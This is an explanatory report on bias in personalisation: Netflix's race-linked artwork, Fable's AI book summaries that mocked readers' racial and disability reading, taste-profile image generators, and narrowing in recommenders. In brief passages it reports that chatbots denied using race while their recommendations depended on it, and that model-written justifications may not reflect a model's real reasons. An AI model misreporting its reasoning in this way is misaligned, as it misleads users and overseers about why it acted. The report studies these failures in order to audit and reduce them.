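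The guess is weaker when the viewer has watched few such films. /Film's *Is Netflix Targeting Users By Race?* mentions a user who felt targeted despite rarely watching "black" titles, so the simple explanation above does not fit. A model could still have picked images of the supporting actors if the user's other viewing, such as particular crime series or stand-up specials, resembled that of people who responded to such images. That would be close to stereotyped taste inference.

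Netflix personalised its pictures by learning from plays, and it showed some Black viewers pictures of minor Black characters. Its staff had put those pictures in the pool of candidates, and Chandrashekar and colleagues write that the company's artists keep the selection algorithms in mind when they create images. It is unproven that Black viewers got such pictures more often than other people did. The evidence is screenshots that people chose to post, and those who saw a picture of the leads had little reason to post it. Random trials would also have shown everyone some odd pictures. Viewing history could plausibly explain the pattern without anyone at Netflix intending it, but that is a conjecture. Axios wrote that it was hard to say whether the algorithms had picked up a preference for minority actors.

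Netflix's reply also differs from its engineers' account ten months earlier, in which they named country and language as possible inputs. Both can be true if the company considered those inputs but did not use them.

### Netflix's newer systems

In 2018, Netflix's system probably had to learn about each picture separately. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026), the company's traditional models represented each picture by an ID number, with no information about what it showed. The new model also receives an embedding of the image, so if a viewer has often responded to pictures of a certain performer, the model can favour pictures that prominently feature that performer in a new title on its launch day.

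An embedding that helps a model recognise a performer probably also reflects skin colour. If a viewer responded to pictures of Black leads in ten films, the model could then choose a picture of the Black supporting actors for an eleventh, even before anyone has played that film. Netflix compared the new model with the old one for a month, during the launch of a new TV home screen. Streaming hours were 0.184% higher with the new model, which Kong and colleagues estimate equals about 350 million hours a year. They report results for plays and viewing time, which would not show whether the pictures had misled anyone about the cast.

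Netflix has also tried having a language model choose the picture. In *Netflix Artwork Personalization via LLM Post-training*, Nam, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of what a person had recently watched and a written description of each available picture, and had it predict which picture the person would prefer. They gave more credit for a correct prediction when there were more pictures to choose from.

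| Method | Score compared with Netflix's production model |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −4.59% |
| Language model with no training on this task | −0.19% |
| The same model after training on 110,000 examples with written reasons | +5.21% |

The untrained model nearly matched a system built on Netflix's own data, presumably by using general associations between kinds of films and kinds of pictures. Those associations could include race, since chatbots have inferred people's race from much weaker hints, such as hobbies.

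The written reasons would make such a choice easier to inspect, but they may not be why the model made it. To produce the training examples, the researchers told a larger model which picture was correct and had it write a justification. If a model trained on these examples chose a picture of two supporting actors, its explanation could cite the viewer's love of ensemble comedies even if that had not influenced the choice.

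### What Fable's summaries contained

In late 2024, Fable, an app for tracking books and joining book clubs, used a language model to write short, teasing summaries of what its users had read. That December, Tiana Trammell, a reader in Detroit, finished three books by Black authors. Her next summary, which she saw on 29 December, called her a "Soulful Explorer" of Black narratives that left "mainstream stories gasping for air". It ended: "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?"

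The Star's *Fable, a book app, makes changes after offensive AI messages* (2025) describes two more cases. One reader of books about people with disabilities received a summary saying her choices "could earn an eye-roll from a sloth". The author Danny B. Groves received a summary with a question about whether he was ever in the mood for the perspective of a straight, cis white man.

The company changed its position several times in four days:

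| Date | Fable's response |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Agreed that Trammell's summary was "not ok" and passed it to its team |
| 1 January 2025 | Apologised, and explained that the summaries were meant to "playfully roast your taste" but should never refer to race, sexuality, religion or nationality |
| 2 January | Confirmed that an AI model wrote the summaries for about two million users; promised an AI label, an opt-out, feedback buttons and an end to the playfulness |
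| 3 January | Announced that it was removing every feature that used AI, including the summaries and the year-end reviews |

*Fable's Reader Summary Features Racism (And Probably AI)* (2025), a post on the romance novel blog Smart Bitches, Trashy Books, preserves the first replies. The Daily Dot's *'What the actual what?'* reports that Chris Gallello, Fable's head of product, made the promises of 2 January in a video. Trammell deleted the app after the video because the company planned to go on using AI. Landymore's *Book App Alarmed as Its AI Starts Mocking Users* reports that, before giving up the feature, Fable removed only the roasting and left the model to summarise the user's taste.

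### From three books to an insult

Gallello said the model was supposed to produce a "fun sentence or two" from the descriptions of a user's books. Fable does not appear to have published its prompt, but the intended fun tone and the book descriptions are enough to explain the result.

The model first has to find something the books have in common. Publishers often mention that a book is about Black characters or Black history, but rarely that a book is about white characters. "Black narratives" was therefore an easy common theme to find for Trammell's three books.

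The model then has to make a joke of the theme. Friendly teasing often exaggerates a habit and recommends the opposite. Someone who reads only Christmas stories might be reminded that the year has eleven other months. When the habit is reading Black authors, the same approach produces a suggestion to read the "occasional white author". A contributor to Smart Bitches, Trashy Books wondered whether Fable had programmed the model to suggest the opposite of what someone was reading. Fable may have done so, but an instruction to roast the reader could have the same effect.

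If this explanation is right, the model did not need to infer Trammell's race, and a white reader of the same three books might have received the same sentence. Trammell objected to "the presumption that I do not read outside of my own race". The summary did imply, based on a few recent books, that she read only Black authors. It also treated white authors as the mainstream and reading Black authors as a departure from it, an assumption the model probably learned from its training text.

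Gallello acknowledged that Fable's filters for offensive language and topics had failed. The sentence in Trammell's summary contains no abusive words, so a filter that looks for slurs would pass it. But it does mention a race, so a check for protected attributes like the one Spotify runs on its profiles should have stopped it.

Fable counted two users who received unacceptable summaries, fewer than the three cases in The Star. The true number may be higher, since many people who dislike a summary probably close it without complaining.

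### What the companies could have tested

Trammell could make her case with one screenshot because the sentence in it named race. Brown's screenshot showed two actors but not why Netflix had chosen them, so even many such screenshots could not settle whether race had played a part. Fable withdrew its feature within a week, while Netflix denied the charge and has since extended its personalisation. Companies may therefore feel more pressure to fix an insulting text than a hidden pattern, even if the pattern affects more people.

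Reading a random sample of summaries would not have helped Fable much. If two summaries in two million were unacceptable, a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 0.1% chance of containing one. The company could have tested the reading lists most likely to go wrong, such as books by Black authors or about disability, religion or gay characters. If one in 50 summaries of lists with three Black authors included advice to try a white one, a tester who read 200 of them would have had only a 2% chance of missing every instance (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02). Fable could also have run a paired test, giving the model similar lists by white authors and checking whether the summaries ever included advice to try a Black one.

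After the complaints, one reader suggested that Fable hire copywriters to write a limited number of summaries and approve them all in advance. Even then, the app might still give a label such as "Diversity Devotee" only to people who read Black authors.

Netflix already had a limited pool of pictures, so it could have checked each one against the cast list. *Ethnic Representation Analysis of Commercial Movie Posters* (2022) found that white actors are on average larger and closer to the centre of posters, and it proposes looking for minor characters who appear too prominently. A picture showing only Ouzts and Brooks would have failed this check, which requires no information about viewers.

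Netflix could have tested whether its choice of picture depended on race by creating pairs of accounts. Both accounts in a pair would have watched the same number of comedies, thrillers and romances from the same years, but the leads would have been mostly Black for one account and mostly white for the other. Netflix would then count how often each account got a picture without the film's leads. Two accounts with different titles but a similar mix of actors would show how much the pictures vary even when the mix of actors is similar, serving the same purpose as a paraphrase control for prompts. Today, the test would have to use titles ranked highly for each account, because Netflix now personalises pictures only for each viewer's top 500 or so.

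Test accounts would not show what happens to real Black viewers. Netflix does not ask members their race, which protects their privacy but prevents the company from checking the complaint directly. It could ask volunteers to state their race for a study and keep the answers out of the recommender. The volunteers could also say whether the poster gave them a fair idea of the film, which plays and viewing hours cannot measure.

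Checking every picture in advance is practical only while designers make a few dozen for each title. Nam and colleagues suggest that services could later generate artwork for individual tastes. If Netflix did this, it would, like Fable, have too many possible outputs to review.

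## Image generators steered by a person's visual taste

To generate a poster for one viewer, a service needs information about what that viewer likes to look at. *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei et al., 2024) turns a person's comments on a few pictures into written lists of liked and disliked visual traits, then applies the lists to every picture that person asks for. Many newer systems represent taste as numbers instead, which have done somewhat better in tests but are much harder for the person to read.

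### How ViPer turns comments into pictures

The researchers generated about 50 images in varied styles and asked each person to choose some and explain what they liked or disliked about them. These comments can show which trait of an image mattered, while a thumbs up or thumbs down can't. For example, someone who likes cool colours but hates pixel art can't express both reactions to cool-coloured pixel art with a single rating. Detailed comments on eight images were enough.

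A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, then extracts the traits. Salehi and colleagues had language models list about 500 traits in 20 categories, such as texture and colour palette, and the vision-language model can add others that a comment mentions. From one person's comments, it listed "Gloomy" and "Highlights and Shadows" as likes, and "Vibrant Colors" and "Naive Art" as dislikes.

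To train the extractor, the researchers invented 5,000 people with about 50 randomly chosen traits each and had GPT-4 write their comments, sometimes with typos or sarcasm. The random choice probably helps against stereotyped taste inference, since it doesn't link pastel colours to women, for example. The underlying model may still have learned such links elsewhere.

The image generator, Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by numbers that a text encoder computes from the request. ViPer changes those numbers:

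*p* = E(request) + β (E(likes) − E(dislikes))

E is the text encoder, and β is the strength of the profile, which the user sets with a slider between 0 (no personalisation) and 1. ViPer also pushes the picture towards the user's likes and away from their dislikes at every denoising step.

ViPer's formula subtracts the dislikes, so it should avoid the problem Spotify had with "no electronic music", where the encoder treated a rejected genre much like a requested one. However, comments seem to reveal dislikes less well than likes. GPT-4 reconstructed the traits of 50 invented people from their comments, then tried to pick each person out of five candidates. It succeeded 92% of the time using the likes and 46% using the dislikes, compared with 20% for guessing.

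### Twenty people rank the pictures

Salehi and colleagues asked 20 people to comment on 8 to 20 images each. For up to 15 new requests, each person then ranked eight pictures, one of which ViPer had made for them.

| The other seven pictures | Own picture ranked first | Own picture in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| Personalised for other people | 65.4% | 82.2% |
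| Random ranking, for comparison | 12.5% | 25.0% |

The pictures made for other people served the same purpose as Deezer's decoy profiles, and they show that ViPer did more than make pictures prettier in general. But the researchers had tried to limit the overlap between participants' tastes, which makes other people's pictures easier to reject. Participants had also just described their taste in words, so they may have favoured pictures that visibly matched their comments.

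The team also tried having a language model rewrite each request to include the person's traits. The rewritten requests tended to be long, and some omitted traits or key parts of the original request. ViPer's encoder accepts only 77 tokens and may also overlook some of the traits in a long list.

### Systems that learn from choices

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, reused ViPer's list of traits but dropped the comments. They compressed the traits into 50 dimensions and trained a model to score any picture on each one. A person's taste is then a set of 50 weights, λ, which the system learns from past choices between two pictures:

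P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · (*s*A − *s*B)))

Here *s*A and *s*B are the two pictures' scores. For 631 real users, personal weights predicted about 77% of choices the system had not seen, compared with roughly 70% for one set of weights shared by everybody. For someone who has made few choices, the system starts from weights common to all users and learns how the person differs. This resembles Grundy's ANY-PERSON stereotype, a default that isn't based on any group.

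To make a picture, the system adjusts the random noise until the result scores well on the person's weights. Bai and colleagues compared the results with unpersonalised pictures from the same generator:

| Method | Won against the unpersonalised picture |
|---|---|
| Learned weights | 63.0% |
| Generator fine-tuned on users' preferences | 58.5% |
| Written profile added to the request | 55.7% |

The written profile did only slightly better than chance. But the judge was GPT-5.5, working from a profile it had written from ten of the person's choices, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-5.5's description of the person's taste.

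In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected 70,000 human ratings of about 5,000 generated images and trained a model to predict how much a particular person would like an image. To match an image to that person's taste, a language model writes 20 versions of the request, the generator makes an image from each, and the trained model picks the one it predicts the person will like best. The process repeats up to five times.

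In a study by Maerten and colleagues with 7,650 comparisons, pictures optimised for the person judging them scored 1065 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, pictures optimised for other participants scored 1038, and unoptimised ones scored 1016. On the usual version of that scale, a person would prefer their own picture to someone else's only about 54% of the time, and to an unoptimised one about 57% of the time. Under the same kind of statistical model, ViPer's 65.4% would correspond to winning about 93% of such pairs. Some of this gap probably comes from differences between the tests. ViPer's participants had distinct tastes in art styles, while many of Maerten and colleagues' examples are photographs of rooms full of plants, which leave less room for differences in taste.

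Their predictor also uses a short text about the person, including age and gender. When the researchers averaged the users in each age range and steered the same request toward each average, the pictures for younger people had more saturated colours. This difference comes from real ratings, so it is better founded than a language model's guess. Giving a 25-year-old saturated pictures because of their age alone would still be stereotyped taste inference.

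*PreferThinker* (2025) still uses a written taste profile. It predicts a user's likes and dislikes for five visual attributes and rewrites the image request to match. The paper lists age, gender and culture among the influences on taste that these attributes miss, but adding them would put identity cues into the profile.

### Video and commercial products

Video generation from taste profiles has so far advanced furthest in advertising. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. A recommender predicts codes for the subjects and creative style a person will like. A language model translates the codes into written instructions for each shot, and other programs produce the clip. The full system earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than Kuaishou's existing generative recommender.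 Better codes alone, with no generated clips, accounted for 0.90 percentage points of that gain, so generating the clips added about one percentage point.

*NextAds* (2026) describes a process that uses text for more of its steps. A model writes a profile from a person's viewing history, picks the interest that best suits the product, and writes a storyboard with camera movements for every two or three seconds.

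According to Google's *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app*, a user can type "Design my dream house" and the app fills in the details using tastes gathered from connected Google apps. The feature is opt-in and was first offered to paying subscribers in the United States. Sharon (2026), in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*, announced on 29 June that all eligible US users could use it for free.

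A "Sources" button shows which photo Gemini chose as a guide, and users can ask the app what else it used. Its answers may be wrong, because chatbots that denied using race had often changed their recommendations based on it.

Midjourney, an image generator, learns a profile from a user's choices between pictures. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* gives 40 ratings as the minimum and 200 as the point by which a profile should be fairly stable. Users can keep several profiles or build one from pictures they upload. The profile has no text to correct, so a user who dislikes the results has to rate more pictures.

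### A director's name becomes a list of traits

People using image generators often name an artist to specify a style. *Stylebreeder* (2024) counted 208,000 requests that mentioned one Russian illustrator, Ilya Kuvshinov. Directors' names serve the same purpose in *CineVision*, a storyboard tool by Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), who used its "Ridley Scott Director Style" setting to change the lighting, composition and atmosphere of scenes from the horror film *Insidious*.

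Suppose someone comments that they love Wes Anderson. The extractor has to turn the name into traits it can use. Paste's *What AI (and Everyone Else) Misunderstands About Wes Anderson* lists the obvious ones as perfect symmetry, pastel colours, deadpan faces, tableau-like compositions and kitsch design. A system then writes some of them into a short style description. *FilmWorld* (2026), which turns novels into films, does this for Studio Ghibli with phrases such as "soft watercolor textures" and "gentle natural lighting", and adds the description to the instructions for its image generator. An Anderson version might read:

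*Wes Anderson style, symmetrical framing, pastel palette, deadpan faces, storybook sets.*

These eleven words leave out most of what a fan might mean. Paste mentions the humour, the warmth and a director who is open to accidents on set. The Bulwark notes that Anderson's first film, *Bottle Rocket*, has traces of Martin Scorsese and the French New Wave, and that the familiar style became dominant only with *The Life Aquatic*. Someone whose favourite is *Bottle Rocket* would get pastels they never asked for. The Bulwark also considers odd details central to the style, such as a box of hand grenades that a character hands out like party favours. An image generator could draw the grenades, but a list of visual traits would not lead it to invent them.

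Both essays are hostile to AI art in general, but there is evidence that even a film's look is more than its palette. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Film Look Transfer*, trained a classifier to recognise 30 films from single frames, and it correctly identified 98.7% of frames it had not seen. When three methods transferred only a film's colours to new pictures, the classifier recognised the film in 11% to 19% of them. Song and colleagues also show that a single still is a poor reference. One dim interior from *Dune* pushed every new picture towards black and white, while a set of frames recovered the film's sandy colours.

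Artists also notice the loss. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), visual artists rated how well they recognised their own style in ChatGPT's imitations of their work, giving an average of 3.58 out of 10. Nobody seems to have asked film directors the same question.

### The same traits in every picture

ViPer adds the same numbers to every request, whatever the request is about. A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that a request for a wedding has the numbers (1, 0, 0), one for a war memorial has (0, 1, 0), and the Anderson traits are (0, 0, 1). Without the profile, the two requests have a cosine similarity of 0. With it, they become (1, 0, β) and (0, 1, β), and

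similarity = β² / (1 + β²)

At β = 0.5 the similarity is 0.2, and at β = 1 it is 0.5. The pictures of the wedding and the memorial would both tend to be pastel and symmetrical. The person may want that only for the wedding, but the profile does not record which occasions a preference applies to.

Stronger traits can also take over the subject of an image. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a user labelled "Imaginative Child", who likes unicorns and rainbows and gets them on helmets, guitars and watchtowers. In one of Maerten and colleagues' examples, a request for house plants against raw concrete walls gained a "mystical forest" in two separate runs for the same person. They present this as proof that the method finds a stable taste. It also suggests that the taste can override the request, which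 described bare concrete and cold grey stone.

A lower β weakens every trait equally, so it would also make the wedding less Anderson-like. Midjourney allows separate profiles, which work better for someone who can sort their requests in advance. It would be more convenient if the model used only the traits that suit each request, as NextAds does with interests and products, but the choice would then depend on which traits the model associates with which requests.

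### When a film culture changes the people

A person who writes "likes Japanese cinema" may mean still cameras and quiet rooms. If the system adds these words to a request for a mother playing with her children in a park, the generator may also change how the mother looks. *Imagining the Far East* (2025) reports how image models respond when users name an East Asian culture directly. One participant asked for a Japanese mother playing with her children and got a woman in a kimono, though mothers don't generally wear kimonos to parks. Another asked for a Korean girl shopping and got one in a shop selling traditional Korean dress. South Asian participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) described similar clichés, such as India as a land of snake charmers.

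In these cases the culture was part of the request, so it is an inference that a profile would have the same effect. The effect is likely wherever the system just joins the profile to the request, because nothing indicates that "Japanese" describes the camera work and not the family. Reference pictures cause a related problem when their subject appears in the new picture along with their style, which *Only-Style* (2025) calls content leakage.

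The people in a picture need not change with its style if the system specifies them separately. FilmWorld drew the same shot in five styles and the characters stayed consistent, although this was a single example. Song and colleagues' own method goes further by applying a film's look to a finished picture while preserving its outlines. A service could generate the mother in the park without the taste profile and add the look afterwards, but this would not produce still camera shots or quiet rooms.

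### When accepted pictures count as evidence

A generator can also create the evidence for its own profile of a user. Suppose the film fan has liked ten pictures, six of them neon-lit, and the system concludes that they like neon and puts it in every picture it makes. The fan accepts 20 of these because the subjects are good, which raises the share of neon among their liked pictures from 60% to 87% (26 of 30). Their taste has not changed, and they might have accepted the same scenes in daylight.

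Kuaishou's system could reinforce its own predictions about a person's taste, because it learns from clicks and purchases on clips that it generated to match those predictions. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a woman aged 25 to 34 whose profile lists interests in a young mother's lifestyle, baby care and household essentials. If she buys nappies from a clip about them, the purchase supports the profile, but the system cannot learn from her clicks or purchases that she also likes camping if it never makes clips about it. *MAPS* (2026), another system for video advertisements, revises its written profile after each advertisement a person sees. Bai and colleagues warn that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences.

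Their formula suggests a partial safeguard. It depends on the difference between two pictures' scores, so a choice between two equally neon pictures leaves the weight on neon unchanged, while a choice between a neon street and the same street in daylight can change it. A service could therefore occasionally include a picture that departs from the profile and learn only from choices between contrasting pictures. Written profiles could at least distinguish between sources of evidence. The prompt in *TailorMind* (2026) instructs a model to trust things the user has interacted with more than things the system suggested, and to give a reason for each preference. Finding out whether such loops narrow what people see over months would require long-term data.

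### A paired-profile test for pictures

The paired-prompt tests on film lists have a natural counterpart for pictures. The tester keeps the request fixed, swaps the profile, generates many pictures with each one, and compares the people, the setting and the variety. For the film fan, the request could be "a couple waiting for a night bus", with 100 pictures per version. These results are invented:

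| Profile added to the request | Couple looks East Asian | Signs in Chinese | Variety of settings (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% | 0.80 |
| Likes neon light, blurred motion and deep colours | 11% | 6% | 0.62 |
| The same traits in other words | 12% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Likes the films of Wong Kar-wai | 64% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Likes the films of Michael Mann | 6% | 0% | 0.55 |

The last column is the normalised entropy that Kantharuban and colleagues used for neighbourhoods, here calculated over types of setting. The profile without a name is the important comparison. It gives the couple a Wong-like look and hardly changes who they are, so the 53-point difference in the first column comes from the name. The margin of error for a difference between two shares is roughly

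1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With 100 pictures per version, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points for the difference between 64% and 11%, which is clearly real, and about 8 points for the difference between 11% and 8%, which could be chance.

The row with no profile is a reference point, not a neutral standard. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight image generators and found that the racial mix of the faces they produced by default was far from that of the world's population. The reworded profile is a paraphrase control, which is as necessary for testing pictures as for testing film lists. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that the wording of a request changed the gender of the people in the pictures, and that the effect differed between Google's and OpenAI's generators.

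The people in the pictures also need to be classified. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) does this automatically by comparing each generated person with reference photographs for eight combinations of race and gender. It then tracks how the people change when a system optimises a picture for a model of human preferences. Neon light might mislead such a classifier, since lighting and make-up seem to have altered the skin-tone results in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. Human raters should therefore check a sample, though they can judge only how a person looks, not who the person is meant to be.

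A large difference may be what the user wants, since some fans of Wong Kar-wai would be delighted with a bus stop in Hong Kong. Pictures that contradict the request are clearer failures. To find them, the tester should add requests that specify the people, such as "an elderly Black couple waiting for a night bus", and count how often the profile changes who is shown. For open requests, the tester could show users both versions and ask which they had in mind.

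No published study appears to have run this full test by early December 2026. Maerten and colleagues came closest when they kept the request fixed and swapped age groups, but they examined the style, not the people depicted. *DirectorBench* (2026) changed only the user profile in evaluating generated videos, and some scores moved by more than ten percentage points, but those scores measure how well a video suits a user, not who appears in it. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) found that users' age and gender could affect the content, design and code of software that models wrote for them, which makes a similar effect on pictures plausible.

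Outsiders could try the test now on Midjourney, which lets users apply another person's profile by adding its code to a request. Volunteers could share their codes and run the same requests with each one. They could not see what a profile contains, but they could compare the people shown in the resulting images with the pictures the profile's owner had rated.

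## Whether profile-based recommendation narrows what people see

Narrowing is a fall over time in the variety of what a person sees or consumes. An image generator that adds neon to every picture narrows what its user sees, and a recommender can likewise narrow the range of films, songs or podcasts it offers. Any recommender that learns from past choices may offer more of the same, even without a written taste profile. Whether a written profile makes narrowing worse is a harder question.

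### Spotify's podcast experiment

Between 18 April and 2 May 2019, Spotify tested podcast recommendations on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Each user saw a row of ten podcasts, called "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the home screen. For about half of them, a neural network picked the ten from their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their gender, age band and country. The test compared largely personal recommendations with purely group-based ones, and both used real listening data, not written profiles.

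Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that a personalized row of podcasts raised podcast streams per person by 28.9%. The number of people who tried a podcast rose by 36%, while those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer. Even accurate figures about a listener's group had missed many people whose music was a better guide to their interest in podcasts.

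The personal row also changed how varied the listening was. To measure one person's variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy, which is normalised entropy before the division by its maximum. They calculated it, with natural logarithms, from the share of the person's streams in each of 13 podcast categories, such as comedy or true crime. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personal row. To measure variety across people, the researchers compared each person's shares with the average listener's:

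difference across listeners = average of (1 − cos(person's shares, average shares))²

This rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Four invented listeners show how both changes can happen at once:

| Row shown | What the four listeners play | Entropy of each | Difference across listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular podcasts | Each plays half comedy and half true crime | 0.69 | 0 |
| Personal podcasts | One plays only comedy, one only true crime, one only sport and one only music | 0 | 0.25 |

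With the personal row, each listener's shares have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the average, which gives (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Each person hears less variety, but the four listeners together play four categories instead of two. Conversely, if a recommender sends people with different tastes to the same two hits, each person's variety grows and people become more alike. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender made overall consumption less diverse and left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher.

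The fall in individual variety is less certain than the rise in listening. A podcast can have several category tags, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream evenly among them. Someone who streams only *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, has an entropy of 1.39, more than someone who splits their streams evenly between three podcasts that each have a different tag (1.10). The researchers could not tell how much of the fall came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

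The change in entropy also depends on who is counted. When the researchers included everyone in the test and gave non-listeners an entropy of zero, average entropy rose by 21%, because more people had started listening. Going from no podcasts to three about football hardly narrows what a person listens to. But among people who would have listened with either row, the researchers estimated that entropy fell by 0.070, about as much as in the main comparison.

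Two weeks is too short to show a trend. The differences between the groups shrank quickly once the test ended, which suggests that the row had not created lasting habits. In late May, Spotify gave the personal row to everyone, so in the later data both groups had the same kind of recommendations.

### A loop in which recommendations become data

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, simulated a longer process, in which a recommender learns from choices that it prompted itself. They used film ratings from MovieLens, book reviews from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp, and tested three systems that rely on language models in different ways:

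| System | What the language model does | Model |
|---|---|---|
| LLMRec | Writes profiles of users and items, which a conventional recommender then uses | GPT-4o |
| Cold-Item Aug | Guesses which of two items with no data a user would prefer, and adds the guess to the training data | GPT-4o |
| A-LLMRec | Produces the recommendations itself | OPT-6.7B, a small open model |

Only LLMRec uses written taste profiles. Its user profiles contain the person's likes and dislikes, such as genres and directors, and their supposed age, gender, occupation and country.

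The researchers trained each system on the earlier part of the data (80% for films, 50% for books and businesses) and divided the remaining time into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each person as that person had actually consumed during that time. The simulation recorded the recommended items as if the person had chosen them, and the researchers retrained the system on the enlarged data before the next period.

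A mixing coefficient, α, sets the share of simulated viewing that comes from recommendations. If someone watched *K* films in a period, the simulation includes α*K* recommended films, rounded down, and fills the rest with films the person actually watched. At α = 1, people watch only what the system recommends, while at α = 0.5, about half of the films come from their real viewing.

A hypothetical film fan illustrates the effect of α. Suppose that 60% of the films they choose for themselves are crime films, and that crime films make up the same share of the 20 films in their history. They watch ten more films in each period. The recommender exaggerates their preference, so the share of crime films in its list is always 20 percentage points higher than in their history.

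| Crime films in the fan's history | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% |
| After one period | 67% | 63% |
| After three periods | 76% | 67% |
| After five periods | 82% | 69% |

The fan's taste never changes. The fan's real choices slow the drift, but they cannot undo it while the recommender keeps exaggerating. At α = 0.5, the history would eventually settle at 80% crime films, and by then the recommender would suggest only crime films.

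### Wrong ages, jobs and genders

Before running the loop, Park and colleagues checked the profiles. MovieLens records its users' gender, age and occupation, so they could compare these with what GPT-4o had inferred for 5,400 people. Their error rate is

1 − (number of generated attributes that match the true ones / number of generated attributes)

The figure for gender must count people whose gender the model got wrong, because a profile can hardly invent a gender that is missing from the data. The rate is nonetheless described as one of invented attributes.

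A useful comparison is a rule that gives everyone the most common label. About 72% of the dataset's users are men, 35% are aged 25 to 34, and 13% are students, the largest occupation group.

| Attribute | Error rate of the profiles | Approximate error rate if everyone got the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25% | 28% |
| Age | 74% | 65% |
| Occupation | 93% | 87% |

The profiles were barely better than this rule for gender and worse for age and occupation. The age result depends on how the researchers matched ages to the dataset's seven bands. The occupation result probably understates the profiles' accuracy, because the dataset allows only a fixed list of jobs and the model could give any job. It labelled many people film critics, a job that is not on the list and that so many of them are very unlikely to have. When the researchers switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B,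 the new labels included "blue-collar worker", which might fairly describe someone listed as a tradesman.

GPT-4o seems to have done the reverse of stereotyped taste inference, using stereotypes to guess people's gender from their tastes. It labelled 86% of the film raters as men but only 12% of the Amazon book reviewers. Amazon's data do not include gender, so nobody can check the second figure. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the model guessed partly from the kind of catalogue, not only from each person's choices.

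The researchers also ran the profile writer twice on the same input. The gender it inferred changed for only 1.7% of the film raters, so it was consistent even when it was wrong. The inferred age and a favourite director each changed for 21%, a disliked genre for 14% and a liked genre for 4%. A person's profile could therefore gain or lose a favourite director even if they had watched nothing new.

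Park and colleagues do not report a run without the demographic fields, so it is unclear how much the wrong genders and ages affected the recommendations. A service could leave these fields out. Spotify, for example, tells its profile writer to avoid sensitive inferences.

### Five periods of feedback

To see whether the systems favoured well-known items, the researchers counted how many interactions each item had in the training data. They compared the average for the recommended items with the average for the items people had actually chosen. If a person's own films had 120 ratings on average and the recommended ones had 300, the popularity gap would be 180.

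LLMRec and Cold-Item Aug recommended more popular items than people had chosen in all three datasets, and the gap generally widened over the five periods. A-LLMRec either did not favour popular items or favoured them slightly less than people's own choices did. But 4% of the films, 7% of the books and 13% of the businesses it recommended did not exist. Park and colleagues suspect that these invented items made its lists look more diverse.

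This is the most direct evidence that profile-based recommendation can concentrate exposure, but it measures the gap against people's real choices, not against the same recommender without the written profiles. Conventional recommenders also tend to favour popular items, so some of LLMRec's gap may come from the underlying recommender rather than the profiles.

The errors in the profiles stayed roughly constant through the loop. After five periods, the profiles labeled 86.8% of the film raters as male, up from 85.9%, and the error rate for occupation was still above 93%.

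Park and colleagues also report that users' behaviour diverged. They split users into two groups by their behavioural embeddings at the end of the simulation, then traced the same groups back to the start. For A-LLMRec on films, the distance between the groups' centres grew from 3.73 to 9.29. They saw similar trends in the other language-model systems, but little or none in LightGCN, a conventional recommender run through the same loop.

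This separation resembles polarisation but does not show that people saw narrower selections. The two groups had watched nearly the same mix of genres, and A-LLMRec recommended nearly the same mix of popular and obscure films to both, whereas LightGCN's groups differed clearly in both respects. The separation appears only in A-LLMRec's internal numbers, where a user could not notice it, and may partly reflect those numbers growing larger with each retraining. The finding is still a reason to keep monitoring such systems.

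The same caution applies to the researchers' evidence that A-LLMRec relied on its own earlier suggestions, which comes from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of its input influences the next step. At α = 1, for 86% to 92% of users, the film, book or business with the highest weight was one the system had previously recommended. At α = 0.5, the figure was 45% to 65%. But at α = 1 every new item in a person's history is a recommended one, and at α = 0.5 about half are, so a model that simply gave the most weight to recent items would produce much the same figures.

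### Simulated users who accept everything

The main objection to the simulation is that its users never refuse a recommendation. Real people skip, search for something else or close the app, and each refusal gives the system information about their taste. Park and colleagues acknowledge this by calling α = 1 a stress test rather than a realistic setting.

The mixed runs partly address the objection. At α = 0.5, the popularity bias and the errors remained but were generally weaker. On films, A-LLMRec's recall, a measure of accuracy, fell by up to 6% between the first and last periods when people consumed only recommendations, but rose by 24% when half of their consumption was real. Regularly including choices that the system did not make seems to keep its recommendations closer to what people like.

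But users in the mixed runs still accept every recommended item, so these runs do not test refusal. The rest of what they consume comes from old records of what people chose without seeing the simulated recommendations. Someone with one Yelp review in a period gets no recommended businesses at α = 0.5, because half of one rounds down to zero. The average Yelp user in the simulation has fewer than six reviews over all five periods, so recommendations probably make up well under half of the consumption in that run.

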